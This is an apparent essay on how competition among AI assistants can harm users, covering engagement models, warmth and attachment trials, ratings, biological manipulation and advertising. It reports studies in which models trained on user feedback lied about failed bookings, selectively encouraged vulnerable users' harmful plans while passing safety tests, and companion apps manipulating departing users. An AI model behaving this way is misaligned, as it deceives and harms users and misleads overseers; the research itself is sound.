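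By February, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users were choosing GPT-4o, but more people wanted it. Free users could not select it, and subscribers had to pick it over a newer default. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month, so 0.1% of its daily users could be several hundred thousand people. Losing that many users is a small loss for OpenAI, but they would be enough to support a smaller company that offered a similar companion.

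## Why users' choices can work against their own good

Users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which shows that they wanted it back but not that it was good for them. People can choose things that they don't enjoy, wouldn't endorse after thinking it over, or don't benefit from. Someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot until two in the morning may have stopped enjoying it an hour earlier, and may regret it the next day and do worse at work for lack of sleep.

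Companies mostly see what people choose. Engagement optimization, which means tuning a product so that people use it more often and for longer, serves users well if they use a product more when it is better for them. The economics of self-control offers a way to work out when this is true.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person scrolling through posts or videos as two decision-makers. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it can predict how a visit will probably go. Kleinberg and colleagues measure welfare by the reflective self's judgment.

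Three numbers describe the content. The value *v* is an item's average worth to the reflective self while that self is still interested. The span *q* is the chance that the reflective self stays interested after each item. The "moreishness" *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The time each item takes would be worth *W* if the person spent it on something else.

While the reflective self is interested, it gains *v* − *W* per item, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. After that it gets nothing from the content and loses *W* on each further item, but it can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Expected welfare *S* and session length *T* are therefore

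*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *S* would be negative, the person stays away. Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, so the person wants five items and gains 2 from each.

| Moreishness *p* | Unwanted items | Session length *T* | Welfare *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

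A company that tracked only session length would think the product was improving as *p* rose to 0.9. Just past 0.91, the person would quit. In the earlier inequality, *d*, the fraction of dissatisfied users who leave, would stay at zero until the product was worse for them than not using it.

Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If the company raised the span from 0.8 to 0.9 and left moreishness at zero, the session would grow from five items to ten and welfare would double to 20. Raising moreishness to 5/6 instead would also produce a ten-item session, but with a welfare of 5. The company cannot distinguish these two changes by session length alone. In this model, it wants to make users happy but wrongly assumes that people who stay longer are happier.

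Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that keeps people longest is not the best for them, it must be either more moreish or longer in span but lower in value. An example of the second kind is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximizing time spent is nearly harmless. When moreishness (*p*) is never above 0.1, value (*v*) is always between 2.9 and 3.1, and the best session is five items long, it lowers the user's welfare by at most about 1.3 out of roughly 10.

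Some moreishness can help, because fun content is often better content. If value rises with moreishness as *v* = 3 + *p*, welfare in the example peaks at about 11.5 when *p* is 0.55, then falls as *p* rises further.

The model has only one platform. With two, the reflective self would presumably open the one that treated it better, so competition could undo much of the damage. But this depends on people predicting their own behavior accurately and choosing in a calm moment, and someone with an assistant already open may do neither. The model also fits open-ended conversations better than tasks with a clear end. A programmer usually stops when the program runs, but a conversation about a breakup has no such stopping point, and an assistant that ends each reply by offering to say more may work a little like a video site that plays the next clip automatically.

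### Social media as a collective trap

People can also end up with a product that, on reflection, they would rather not have. The best evidence comes from social media rather than AI. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked how much students would want to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Users wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By this standard measure, 93% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users benefited from the product.

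The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. They promised to do this if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there. In this case, the average user would pay $28 to have the TikTok accounts deactivated and $10 for the Instagram accounts. Among active users, 64% on TikTok and 48% on Instagram put a negative value on the product's existence. Students without accounts would pay more, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

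When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. Each student was better off with an account as long as the others had one, so self-control would not have solved the problem. The same questions about map apps produced a large positive value, which suggests that the results for TikTok and Instagram don't come from a general dislike of technology companies or from the wording of the questions. Students put the chance of a mass deactivation at only about 45%, but those who thought it more likely valued the product even more negatively. These amounts come from the 2023 working paper. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) again report that welfare is positive by the standard measure and negative once they count the harm to people who don't use the product.

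AI assistants probably resemble maps more than TikTok for most purposes, since a person who uses one to fix a spreadsheet loses little if friends don't use it. A trap is more plausible where people compete. Students might use AI for essays, and job applicants for cover letters, only because others do. Switching assistants would not help them, because their complaint is that everyone uses AI.

### Wanting an assistant more while liking it less

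Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure of something, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together but can separate, as they do in addiction. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two separate when people use AI. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which participants talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

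The five versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking", which meant joking, simulating emotion, claiming life experience and showing interest in the user. The researchers created them by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with this behavior and adding or subtracting measured amounts of it, rather than by writing different instructions. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100 unless noted.

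| Measure | Average advantage of the warm versions | How the gap changed over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |
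| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 | Measured only before and after |

People liked the warm AI most at first and less as they got used to it, while people with the cold AI gradually came to like it more. Sadness when conversations ended rose over time with the warm AI and fell with the cold one. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 who also talked about personal matters.

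The evidence for wanting is weaker than the evidence for liking. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI. The study also required them to talk to it every day, so the trial cannot show that they would have returned more often by choice. At the end, people could spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did, but the warm versions as a group got no more goodbyes than the cold ones.

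People's sense of being understood declined with every version, and fastest with the warm ones. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, it grew fastest with the sycophantic AI. The results may conflict because agreeing with someone and acting like their friend are different behaviors.

The amount of warmth matters most for competition between assistants. People preferred a moderately warm AI to a cold or very warm one, and moderate warmth also produced the most attachment. Among 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and scored for warmth, newer models were warmer, and the typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from Llama's default to that peak. A provider that follows users' first impressions, as short A/B tests encourage, therefore has a reason to add more warmth, even though much of its appeal fades within a month.

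Four weeks of conversation did not improve people's emotional or social health, whichever version they used. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a second randomized trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, which also found no lasting gain in well-being. The two teams overlap, so the results are not fully independent.

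### Conversations that users rate highly

Sharma and colleagues, who did most of their analysis at Anthropic, looked for harm in ordinary use by examining 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each harm, using Claude models to grade the conversations.

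Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe potential for at least one harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed with users that they were under surveillance, or repeatedly wrote messages for them to send to a romantic interest.

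The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, they had acted in ways that seemed to go against their values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they regretted at once. These rates are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following advice won't go back to tell the assistant.

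Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had already adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a much lower share, which the researchers attribute to regret.

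So users seem to give lower ratings to harm they recognize and higher ratings to some harm they don't. This is only a correlation. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The grading was also rough. Claude's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

High ratings also do not necessarily push later models toward harm. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers. The share of such answers did not change much, which is better than an increase but means the preference model did little to correct the problem.

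### When a choice is a mistake

A skeptic could accept all of these numbers and still side with the users, arguing that people value comfort and convenience and that overriding their choices for their own good is paternalism. Someone who asks an assistant to write a difficult text message may be doing what others do when they ask an articulate friend. A conversation that cheers someone up but doesn't improve their mental health a month later does as much for them as most novels do. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial did feel better right after talking to a warm AI, and for 45% of them, liking and wanting rose together.

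Sharma and colleagues accept part of this, saying that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself and that the high ratings may reflect a real wish to defer. Their definition of harm also assumes that each person has to discover their own values. Someone who takes moral guidance from a priest may reasonably disagree. Anthropic says that Claude's influence on users' personal lives is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The company has an interest in saying so, but the low rates of severe harm are consistent with the claim.

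The objection is strong against an observer who simply finds it sad that people confide in a machine. It is much weaker when the complaint comes from the user, such as someone who immediately regrets sending a message. The most useful evidence is therefore what users say or do when they are in a position to judge.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out whether users benefit from the time they spend. A company can ask people how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the example with *p* = 0.9, a person who wanted five items saw fourteen. The company can also suggest a break, since a person who is still interested will continue and one who is only hooked will probably leave. If more users turn on break reminders as sessions get longer, or if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the extra time is probably not doing users good. Regret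 should not be the only measure, because someone who never opens the app has no regret about time spent on it.

Researchers could also ask users of AI companions the questions that Bursztyn and colleagues asked. A longer trial could measure outcomes that participants said in advance they cared about, such as sleep or friendships, then show them the results and let them choose an assistant again. If they still chose the warm one, an observer would have little reason to call that choice a mistake.

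None of this helps someone who never discovers the error. Most of the users who adopted false beliefs after talking to Claude expressed no regret, and would presumably have said in a survey that they were satisfied. To find out whether the assistant harmed them, someone has to check the facts, such as whether a user who believed they were being followed really was, and what they lost by acting on that belief.

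## How competition for users can reward misleading them

The discussion so far has assumed that providers compete to satisfy preferences users already have. A provider can also change what users want, make them less inclined to leave, or profit from something users cannot check. Biologists have found similar behavior between species that trade with each other, and they call it manipulation. Like "cheating," the term does not imply intent.

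### Manipulation in nature

Cleaner fish often hover above a client fish and stroke it with their fins, with their mouths pointing away from it so that they cannot be feeding. In *Cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus manipulate client reef fish by providing tactile stimulation*, Bshary and Würth watched 12 cleaners on Egyptian reefs for 112 hours. They compared what happened when a cleaner stroked a departing client and when it kept inspecting the client instead. Among the species for which the results differed, stroking stopped more clients in all but one. Even after a bite had made the client jolt and swim off, stroking worked better in 12 of 14 species. The study was observational, so cleaners may have stroked the clients that were easiest to stop.

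In the earlier inequality, stroking lowers *d*, the fraction of dissatisfied partners who leave, without making the cleaning better. But competition for clients does not seem to be the reason for the stroking, since choosy clients, which can visit other cleaners, got no more of it than residents, and predators got the most. Stroking may also be good for the client, since later work found that physical contact lowers stress in surgeonfish.

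Caterpillars of the butterfly *Narathura japonica* affect their partners more directly. Ants guard them and drink a nutritious secretion they produce. In *Lycaenid Caterpillar Secretions Manipulate Attendant Ant Behavior*, Hojo, Pierce and Tsuji (2015) found that ants that had drunk the secretion walked less and were more likely to turn aggressive when the caterpillar put out its tentacles. Their brains also contained less dopamine, a chemical messenger that affects movement. Ants that ate reserpine, a drug that interferes with dopamine, also moved less, which supports the idea that the change in dopamine keeps the ants nearby. Hojo and colleagues point out that the exchange may be parasitism unless the ants gain more from the food than they lose by guarding. In *A symbiotic aphid selfishly manipulates attending ants via dopamine in honeydew*, Kudo, Aonuma and Hasegawa (2021) report that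 aphids also get stronger protection by changing the behavior of the ants that guard them.

Acacia trees make the ants that live on and defend them dependent on the trees' nectar. The nectar contains almost no sucrose, and adult workers cannot digest sucrose. National Geographic (2013) reports that the biologist Martin Heil found the necessary enzyme, invertase, working in the larvae, although biologists had assumed that the ants lost this ability through evolution. *Partner manipulation stabilises a horizontally transmitted mutualism* (2013), by Heil and his colleagues, shows that chitinase, one of the main proteins in the nectar, quickly blocked invertase activity in fluid from the ants' guts. A worker's first adult meal of nectar therefore makes her dependent on food with almost no sucrose.

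This is a switching cost that the seller creates, but it does not necessarily harm the ant. An ant that can eat only from its tree gains by defending the tree well. The tree also needs its ants, because its leaves lack the alkaloids that protect other acacias. Hammerstein and Noë argue that the best protection against cheating is the common interest created by such mutual dependence. A provider with a billion users does not depend on any one of them, so a user who comes to depend on its assistant lacks this protection.

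### How deception spreads without intent

A caterpillar whose secretion keeps ants guarding it is more likely to survive and have offspring that make the secretion too, and it doesn't have to understand what the secretion does to the ants. Similarly, a company can end up with an assistant that misleads users even if all its engineers want an honest one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a travel-booking example of how this can happen.

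1. The assistant tries to book a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that the user cannot see. The assistant usually reports the failure, but its replies vary, and occasionally it says that the booking went through.
2. The user rates the reply immediately. Many users who hear about a failure are annoyed and give a thumbs down. Those who get the false confirmation are pleased.
3. The company trains the next version to produce more replies like the ones that users approved.
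4. The next version lies slightly more often, its average rating goes up, and the company takes this as progress and repeats the process.

Suppose that 1% of an assistant's replies are false confirmations and the rest are honest reports, and that users approve 90% of the false confirmations but only 45% of the honest reports. If each new version gives the two kinds of reply in the proportions found among the previous version's approved replies, the odds of a false confirmation double with each version. After seven new versions, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 128:99, so about 56% of replies are false confirmations.

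Users can stop this only by finding out in time. If a fraction *k* of them discover the lie before they rate the reply, and then disapprove, false confirmations spread as long as

0.9 · (1 − *k*) > 0.45,

which means as long as fewer than half of them discover it. Someone who learns the truth at the airport may abandon the assistant, but the approving rating is already in the training data. A company could reduce the problem by asking for ratings later, when users know how things turned out.

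Competition can reward misleading users even when companies don't train their assistants on ratings. If users stay with whichever assistant leaves them most satisfied, the one that most often glosses over its failures gains customers, although nobody at the company planned it. An honest company that sees its rivals' ratings rise is then under pressure to copy whatever they are doing.

### Training on users' ratings

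Williams and colleagues tested this process on models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. All the users were simulated, mostly by another copy of the same model. The assistant discussed personal problems, booked travel, advised users who were considering something harmful, and answered political questions. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained it on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

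The assistant began to behave harmfully within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with political views, however extreme. In the booking task, it falsely claimed success or tried to talk users out of the trip.

In these runs, every user rewarded such behavior, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the personal-problems task with a mixture of users. The background notes described some as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The rest were independent and did not. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the notes did not say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

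The targeting happens because it earns the highest total rating. An assistant that encouraged everyone would annoy the 98%, and one that encouraged nobody would lose the approval of the 2%. Williams and colleagues point out that training on ratings from paid staff carries less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. An assistant has a good deal of information about its user, especially if it has access to earlier conversations.

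Because the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful encouragement, the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward it. It does show that the number need not be large. Williams and colleagues also cite some evidence from real people. In a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), training on human approval led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions.

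Williams and colleagues let some of the models write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning seldom expressed an open wish to exploit anyone, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, but a provider that checked it for bad intentions would usually have found none.

### Winning customers, voters and followers

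*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what happens to honesty when companies tune models to win an audience. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 fictional people, who read two messages at a time and chose one.

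In the simpler method, El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the second, they also trained it to predict what audience members thought of both messages. They then had the trained models compete against the originals on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for falsehoods and other harms. The table gives the results for the second method.

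| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the original | Share of messages with false claims, original | Share with false claims, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

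False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist language in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behavior more often on social media. El and Zou count populism as a harm, which is debatable, since some voters want it.

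The best-known figures from El and Zou's paper make the trade-off look neater than it was. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from two different training runs. The election figures likewise combine Llama's gain with Qwen's harms. The percentage increases also start from low rates. Qwen's 40% rise in false sales claims, for example, was about four more pitches with false claims in roughly a thousand. When El and Zou repeated the work with a simulated audience described only by facts such as age and income, misleading sales claims and populism still increased, but on average false election claims did not.

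For sales, El and Zou also asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated result. But they never received a product, so they could not discover a false claim and hold it against the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish fabrications.

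Most of Llama's sales gain must have come from something other than deception, such as livelier writing, because Llama gained about six points against its original while its share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points. A company that discarded the pitches GPT-4o flagged would have kept nearly all of the gain. This is fairly good news for a real market, because honesty would lose a company few sales. But the company has to look for the false claims first, and it has no reason to if it considers only sales figures.

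The audience in these experiments chose among messages, not assistants. A business that used the trained model would gain from its misleading pitches, which would harm the business's customers. The results apply to users' own choices mainly when people pick the more appealing of two assistants' answers without checking either.

### Keeping users who say goodbye

Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, sell conversation with an AI friend or partner. They make money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so many of them earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

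Researchers first checked real conversations to see whether people say goodbye to chatbots. People did so in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companion chatbots. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so the people who talk most are also the most likely to tell the app they are about to leave.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how six popular companion apps respond to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 conversations, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye. In 37% of cases, the companion responded with one of six emotional tactics. Some replies appealed to the user's guilt about leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described the companion holding the user back.

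Experiments with 3,300 US adults tested whether such replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. In controlled chats, they increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though probably from a low baseline, since people who have said goodbye normally write little more. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In the final experiment, the same tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app and speak badly of it. These reactions were strongest when the messages were needy or coercive.

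De Freitas and colleagues measured the messages real apps send to a scripted user, and how real people react in a staged chat. They did not measure how long the apps' own customers stay after an app tries to keep them from leaving, or whether they eventually quit. But their results suggest why a company might adopt the tactics without considering the customers it could lose. The extra minutes appear in its data the same day, while the data don't show why a customer cancels two months later. These tactics are an especially bad form of engagement optimization because the user has just said that the conversation is over.

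Competition would probably eliminate the cruder ways of keeping users in a conversation first. A companion that begs people to stay will drive some of them away, but one that ends with "by the way, I took a selfie today" makes people curious rather than resentful. This is a guess based on the experiments, but apps that tested both would have good reason to keep the second.

### Reputation and safety training

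The main restraint on a deceptive seller is the damage to its reputation when people find out. The risk of losing clients that are watching also restrains cleaner fish. However, *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017) reports that some of these fish stroke small resident clients, which attracts the onlookers, so reputation can also be exploited.

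Reputation works best against behavior that many people can see, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that targeted deception would be much harder to expose. If an assistant misleads only 2% of its users, the other 98% can truthfully recommend it, and reviewers who test it will probably get honest answers. The misled users may not realize that anything is wrong, and those who complain will find that other people get sensible answers to the same question.

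Safety training did not solve the problem in these experiments either. Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples throughout training, making up 75% of the data in some runs, and the harmful advice in personal conversations barely decreased. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped, but the assistant could still learn harmful behavior from borderline replies that passed the filter. In the booking task, it stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged users from making one, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination, a tactic that is harder to catch than a false confirmation.

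Some of these measures also made the problem less visible. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the advice much safer. A buyer who relied on published test results could have chosen the more manipulative assistant.

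Other evidence is less discouraging. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not favor disempowering replies. In El and Zou's experiment, Llama made fewer false claims on social media after training on an audience's preferences, so such training does not always make a model less honest. Most of the failures were found in studies that used small models, simulated users and the safety methods available in 2024 and 2025. Providers may now have better methods, but they still have the same commercial incentive.

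Instructing models to be truthful did not prevent the increase in false claims in El and Zou's experiments. Refusing to do the training worked better. When El and Zou tried to tune GPT-4o-mini on campaign statements through OpenAI's commercial service, OpenAI's safety checks rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on tuning a model to sell products or attract followers.

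## Advertisers as the paying customer

A provider that misleads its subscribers risks losing their subscription fees. But most people who use AI assistants pay nothing, and a provider can earn money from them by selling ads. These users still choose the assistant, but advertisers pay for it.

Economists call this a two-sided market. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, describe businesses that have to attract two groups who need each other, and whose success depends on how they split the price between the groups as well as on the total. Newspapers, web portals and free television treat their audience as a loss leader, serving it at or below cost, and make their profit from advertisers. If we call the two sides users and advertisers, a single platform in their simplest model earns

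(*p*ᵤ + *p*ₐ − *c*) · *D*ᵤ · *D*ₐ,

where *p*ᵤ and *p*ₐ are the prices each side pays per transaction, *c* is the cost of a transaction, and *D*ᵤ and *D*ₐ are the fractions of each side willing to take part at those prices. The two fractions multiply, so a platform that drives away users also has less to sell to advertisers.

Suppose an assistant costs $2 a month per user to run, and advertisers will pay $5 a month for each user. If 100 million people would use it for free and 30 million would pay $6 a month, a free version with ads earns 100 million × ($5 − $2) = $300 million a month, and a paid version with ads earns 30 million × ($6 + $5 − $2) = $270 million. Without advertisers, the free version would lose $200 million a month, so the provider would charge $6 and 70 million people would go without.

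Advertisers also change which answers are profitable. In the next example, the provider can slant some of its shopping answers toward sponsors. More slant brings in more money per user but drives more users away. A rival that charges every user a flat $10 a year loses users at the same rate if it slants its answers, but earns no extra money from doing so.

| Share of shopping answers slanted | Users (millions) | Yearly ad income per user | Total with ads ($ millions) | Total with a flat fee ($ millions) |
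|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | $10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 96 | $14 | 1,344 | 960 |
| 40% | 84 | $18 | 1,512 | 840 |
| 60% | 64 | $22 | 1,408 | 640 |

Users can leave either provider equally easily. Their departures deter the flat-fee provider from slanting its answers, but only stop the ad-funded one from going much beyond 40%. A slant that raises ad income per user by a fraction *x* and drives away a fraction *l* of users is profitable when (1 + *x*)(1 − *l*) > 1. A slant that drove away 12% of users, as the bad practice did in the earlier example, would need to raise ad income per user by more than about 14% to be profitable.

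Using several assistants helps people compare them, but it also helps advertisers. Rochet and Tirole show that when one side of a market uses several platforms, the platforms compete harder for the other side. An advertiser that can reach the same person through ChatGPT or Gemini can bargain with both. Providers might respond by lowering ad prices or placing ads more prominently.

### Which assistants carry ads

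In January 2026, before it showed any ads, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that ads would not influence answers, that it would label ads and keep them separate, and that it would not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers. It also said that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts trust ahead of revenue. The US test began on February 9 for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans stayed free of ads. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

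Advertisers cannot see users' ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI uses them to choose ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test that matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user had responded to before. Someone asking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI did not show ads near health, mental health or politics topics, or to users it believed to be under 18. Users can switch off the personalization.

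ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) puts its annualized revenue at $100 million in March, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced $1 billion on August 31. An annualized figure projects recent sales over a full year, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI had earned $1 billion. In April, OpenAI had said it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. By October 21, ads had reached 89 countries, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers had risen from 20,000 to more than 100,000 in about two months.

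Subscribers still brought OpenAI more income than advertisers did. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users in August, so $1 billion a year from advertising was less than $1 per user. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 50 million paying subscribers in February. If each had paid only the US price of Go, they would have brought in $4.8 billion a year. By December, more than 100 million of ChatGPT's over 1.2 billion weekly users were paying subscribers, so about eleven in twelve users still paid nothing.

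Fortune (2024) describes sponsored panels above, below and within Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Google began testing ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, in May 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it would extend them beyond the US, and Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%* reports that Google also plans sponsored recommendations in AI-generated answers.

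Google also changed its position on personal data. In March 2026 it said that people who connected apps such as Gmail to AI Mode saw no ads and that this wasn't changing "right now", though it expected to add ads later. By October it was testing them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* quotes Google's new help page, which says that ads will not be based directly on a user's inbox. However, Google may use the summaries and inferences that AI Mode draws from connected apps to help choose ads. Few people connecting their email are likely to notice this fine distinction.

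Google also moved toward ads in its separate Gemini app. In January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for ads in Gemini, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Still Not Coming To Gemini (Post ChatGPT Ads Announcement)* (2026). By late April, Android Authority's *Gemini's clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026) reported that Google was "open" to ads there.

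Ads brought in $63.1 billion of the $64.2 billion in revenue that Meta's apps earned in the third quarter of 2026, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs*. But Meta says Muse, the personal agent it launched in September, has no ads. Digiday's *Imagining the ad business hiding inside Meta's Muse* describes subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and a possible small fee that merchants would pay when Muse helps someone buy or save. UA.News' *Meta expects higher per-user revenue from Muse than Facebook and Instagram* reports that the average purchase through Muse is $200, and that Mark Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to earn more per user than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta's apps earn from each American.

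A merchant's fee creates a two-sided market even if nobody sees an ad. If the fee were 2%, Meta would earn $4 when a user made a $200 purchase through Muse and nothing when Muse advised the user to keep what they had. International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* quotes another Meta executive, Dina Powell McCormick, on charging a fee when Muse saves people money. That would be better for users. Meta says Muse negotiated one cable bill down by $85 a month, and a 10% share of that saving would earn Meta $8.50 a month for doing what the customer wanted.

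Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain ad-free. It added that it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit that decision.

These companies all say their choices are good for users, and each explanation also suits the company's business. OpenAI says that ads pay for wider access. Hassabis offered a plainer explanation, "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue". That would also fit Google, whose chief business officer told investors that AI Mode had been earning less than it might. Staying ad-free may have helped Anthropic take customers from ChatGPT. The companies may believe what they say, but users can learn more from what each does when keeping a promise would cost it money. Google ended its ad-free treatment of connected apps about seven months after describing the policy.

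### When the sponsor reaches the answer

These companies say they sell space beside an answer, not the answer itself. In Digiday's example, Muse could recommend one hotel and list others below it as "sponsored", so hotels could pay to be listed as alternatives but not to be recommended. If hotels could buy the recommendation, users could not tell whether Muse had picked the best hotel or the highest bidder. Researchers have begun to test what happens when a sponsor influences an AI's answers.

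*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Salvi et al., 2026) reports the largest of these tests with people, two experiments in which a total of 2,012 participants chose eBooks. The researchers picked some of the books at random to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest. People chose them substantially more often when an AI actively promoted them in conversation than when they only got the kind of placement that search engines sell.

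The researchers also compared how people chose between keeping their book and taking $1, and found no significant sign that those who had talked to the AI valued their books less. This suggests the AI did not talk people into books they didn't want. But it is easy to be satisfied with a cheap eBook, and people who never saw a better one wouldn't know what they had missed. The result is weak evidence about insurance or mortgages, where a poor choice costs far more.

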